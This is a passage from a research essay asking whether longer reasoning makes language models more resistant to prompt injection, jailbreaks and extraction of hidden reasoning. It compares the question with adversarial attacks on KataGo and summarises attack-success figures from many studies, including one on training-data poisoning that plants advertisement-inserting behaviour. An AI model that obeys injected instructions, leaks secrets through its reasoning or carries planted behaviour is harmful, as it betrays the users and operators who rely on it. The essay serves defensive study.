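For prompt injection, the attacker's odds of success fell by a factor of about 5.6 as the token budget grew 160-fold. That is a factor of about 2.2 per tenfold increase, the same as for undefended KataGo against the cyclic adversary. The match is a coincidence, because tokens and visits are very different units. The language model faced a fixed set of simple injected instructions, whereas KataGo faced an opponent trained against it. An attack tailored to QwQ-32B might have made extra reasoning look less useful.

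The results reverse if the attacker can see the reasoning. In this setting, Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever unwanted content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, whatever the final answer. R1-Qwen-14B's pass rate on prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000, and its pass rate on prompt extraction fell by about 60 points. Across the models, resistance to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points.

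The explanation is partly arithmetic. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, however the text has gone so far, the probability that this happens within $L$ tokens is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, the probability of at least one leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real risks vary from token to token, but extending the visible text can never reduce the number of leaks in it.

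How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key that appears in the reasoning has already leaked, and dangerous instructions may be as useful there as in the answer. But an injected instruction that appears only in the reasoning usually does no harm, so the drop from 90% to below 20% overstates the practical danger of prompt injection.

If a model uses tools while it reasons, its reasoning can have consequences before it answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write requests to outside software in their reasoning. Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe requests in every case with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in only about 87% of cases with 8,000. KataGo doesn't have this problem, because it can search bad moves without playing them.

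Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully protect it either. In a competition that Wu and colleagues cite, participants exposed the hidden reasoning of both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes extracting hidden reasoning from newer frontier models.

### What newer models add

Most tests on newer models find that reasoning helps somewhat, but the size of the effect varies, and in some tests it hurts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, against Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded without the separate filters that Anthropic uses to detect injected instructions.

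| Test | Opus 5, no thinking | Opus 5, thinking | Sonnet 5, no thinking | Sonnet 5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 3.61% | 2.68% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 84.94% | 90.93% | 40.30% | 19.47% |
| Computer use | 3.57% | 0.18% | 4.86% | 2.25% |

Thinking halved the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 but slightly raised it against Opus 5. In the first row, Sonnet 5 appears to do worse with thinking, but the difference is about 24 successful attacks instead of 12 in 8,000 attempts, concentrated in a few scenarios. The coding results for Opus 5 are hard to interpret because another safety filter sent some requests to an older model, including 57% of those in the test with the older attacker. The card also corrects earlier results in which runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed thinking.

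Even when the models used thinking, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 coding scenarios against Sonnet 5 and in all 40 against Opus 5. It had 200 attempts at each scenario and had trained on the same scenarios, which real attackers usually can't do. The success rate per attempt may fall by half and still leave few scenarios safe from a persistent attacker.

In another test with a trained attacker, attacks succeeded only slightly less often when the model reasoned more. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that its attacker succeeded on 19.4% of first attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the success rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. The researchers didn't retrain the attacker for each setting, so the small decline may partly reflect how well its attacks carry over from one setting to another.

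Reasoning helped far more in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), which tests whether models follow the right instruction when several with different priorities conflict. GPT-5.4 improved from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high effort. Two Claude models got worse at low effort and recovered at medium and high. GPT-5.4 levelled off at around 60% even though the instructions came with explicit priorities, so a model can fail to work out what a clear rule requires.

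Reasoning can also help a model recognise harmful intent that is easy to miss. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spreads the parts of a harmful request across the input, so that the model has to connect them to recognise the purpose. In the shortest inputs, safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. By contrast, *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that two jailbreaks aimed at the reasoning process succeeded more than 85% of the time against OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort.

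### What the model reasons about

The varied results make more sense if protection depends on what the model writes in its reasoning rather than how much. *D-REX* (2025) found that jailbreaks succeeded more often against models that tend to reason at length, but found no consistent relationship between length and success within each model. The difference between models may therefore come from their training. In *RAPO* (2026), models spent 27.9% of their reasoning on safety when they refused a set of disguised harmful requests, and 15.7% when the attack succeeded. This correlation doesn't prove that discussing safety caused the refusals, because a model that is already going to refuse will write more about safety.

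*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers started language-model agents repeatedly from the same situations and measured how much of the variation in outcomes was already fixed when the agent read an injected instruction. Turning on thinking lowered that share by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing only the random sampling settings lowered it by 0.01. With thinking on, agents therefore made part of the decision while reasoning. They often discussed the injected instruction early but decided what to do later.

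Extra thinking seems to work differently for harmful requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that after a model writes a short opening to its reasoning, the rest tends to stay on the same course towards refusing or complying. If so, thousands of extra tokens will often elaborate on a decision the model has effectively made.

Long reasoning can even weaken a model's refusals. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) traced refusals to a signal inside the model that weakened when an attacker got the model to reason at length about something harmless. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy even without an attacker. The researchers built those tasks to find such failures, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high. As the artificial games did for tree search, the tasks show that the failure is possible,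 but they don't show how common it is.

### How close is the parallel with KataGo?

Neither Zaremba and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues cite the attacks on KataGo, so this comparison is an inference from separate experiments. KataGo and reasoning models are similar mainly in that both use extra computation to reconsider a first judgement. KataGo does this by evaluating more positions with the same network and averaging the results. A reasoning model writes text that it can use in later steps, so it can restate the rule, try another method or check a calculation.

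That flexibility is an advantage because a language model could write out a count of a ring's liberties and find a contradiction, whereas KataGo's search has no step that sets aside the network's judgment and counts them. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly recover from disruptions that researchers insert into their reasoning, although recovering makes the reasoning less efficient. But models may detect inserted errors more easily than their own.

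KataGo has a different advantage, because its search can reach a finished game whose result doesn't depend on the network. Written reasoning has no equivalent unless the model can run a program or consult a reliable source. But in Zaremba and colleagues' mathematics tasks, the instruction to ignore the attacker's text was in the prompt from the start, while KataGo has to search several moves ahead before it can detect its mistake from the rules of Go. This may explain why a language model can sometimes reduce an attack's success rate to nearly zero with far fewer steps than KataGo needs.

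The closest parallel to a blind spot comes from *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which planted unwanted behaviour in models through their training data. A model trained to insert advertisements did so about 80% of the time regardless of its reasoning budget. When the planted error was a false idea about a concept, raising the budget from 512 to 2,048 tokens reduced the attack's success by 12%, but the flawed reasoning returned at 4,096 tokens and above. KataGo acquired its error by accident, but in both cases the same training shapes the first judgement and the steps meant to correct it.

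A natural flaw of this kind may underlie prompt injection. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models recognise who is speaking by the style of the text instead of by the labels that mark each speaker. If a model mistakes an outsider's text for its own thoughts or its user's instructions, more reasoning may start from the same mistake. This resembles the way KataGo repeats the same error when it evaluates different positions with a ring.

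Running the model several times and taking a majority vote wouldn't remove such an error. If a model obeys an injected instruction in 25% of independent runs on a given prompt, the majority of 11 runs would obey it only about 3% of the time. If the model obeys in 65% of runs, the majority would obey about 85% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors on prompts the model usually gets right but increases them on prompts it usually gets wrong. Wu and colleagues leave parallel methods like this for future work.

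*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. In its experiments on models that process images and text, those with more training against attacks gained more from extra computation at answering time. The pattern is less consistent in Go, where extra search helped some retrained KataGo networks more than the undefended one but helped others slightly less.

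The defender also has less control over a language model's thinking time. KataGo's operator can fix the number of visits, and the adversary can influence only how the search distributes them. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b averaged 24,180 reasoning tokens on the paper's problems in the standard setting but 11,876 when the input was long. Asking for maximum effort raised both figures by about 14%, so long inputs still reduced reasoning by 51%. A defender who tests a model on short prompts may therefore overestimate how much it will reason in use.

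The attackers in these experiments mostly adapted less than the cyclic adversary, which trained against versions of KataGo that searched. *Climbing the Hill* also trained its attacker at length, but kept it fixed when changing the target's effort. Gray Swan trained the older Shade attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged. Zaremba and colleagues' numerical attack came closer, because they optimised it on reasoning the target had produced at different lengths, and it was also one of the hardest to stop.

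*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which human attackers, who can adapt quickly, succeeded against all 13 models. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models and depended more on a model's family and training method than on its general ability. The competition didn't isolate the effect of reasoning. To match the KataGo experiments, researchers would have to train an attacker against a model at its highest reasoning effort and then measure the attacker's success at every effort level.
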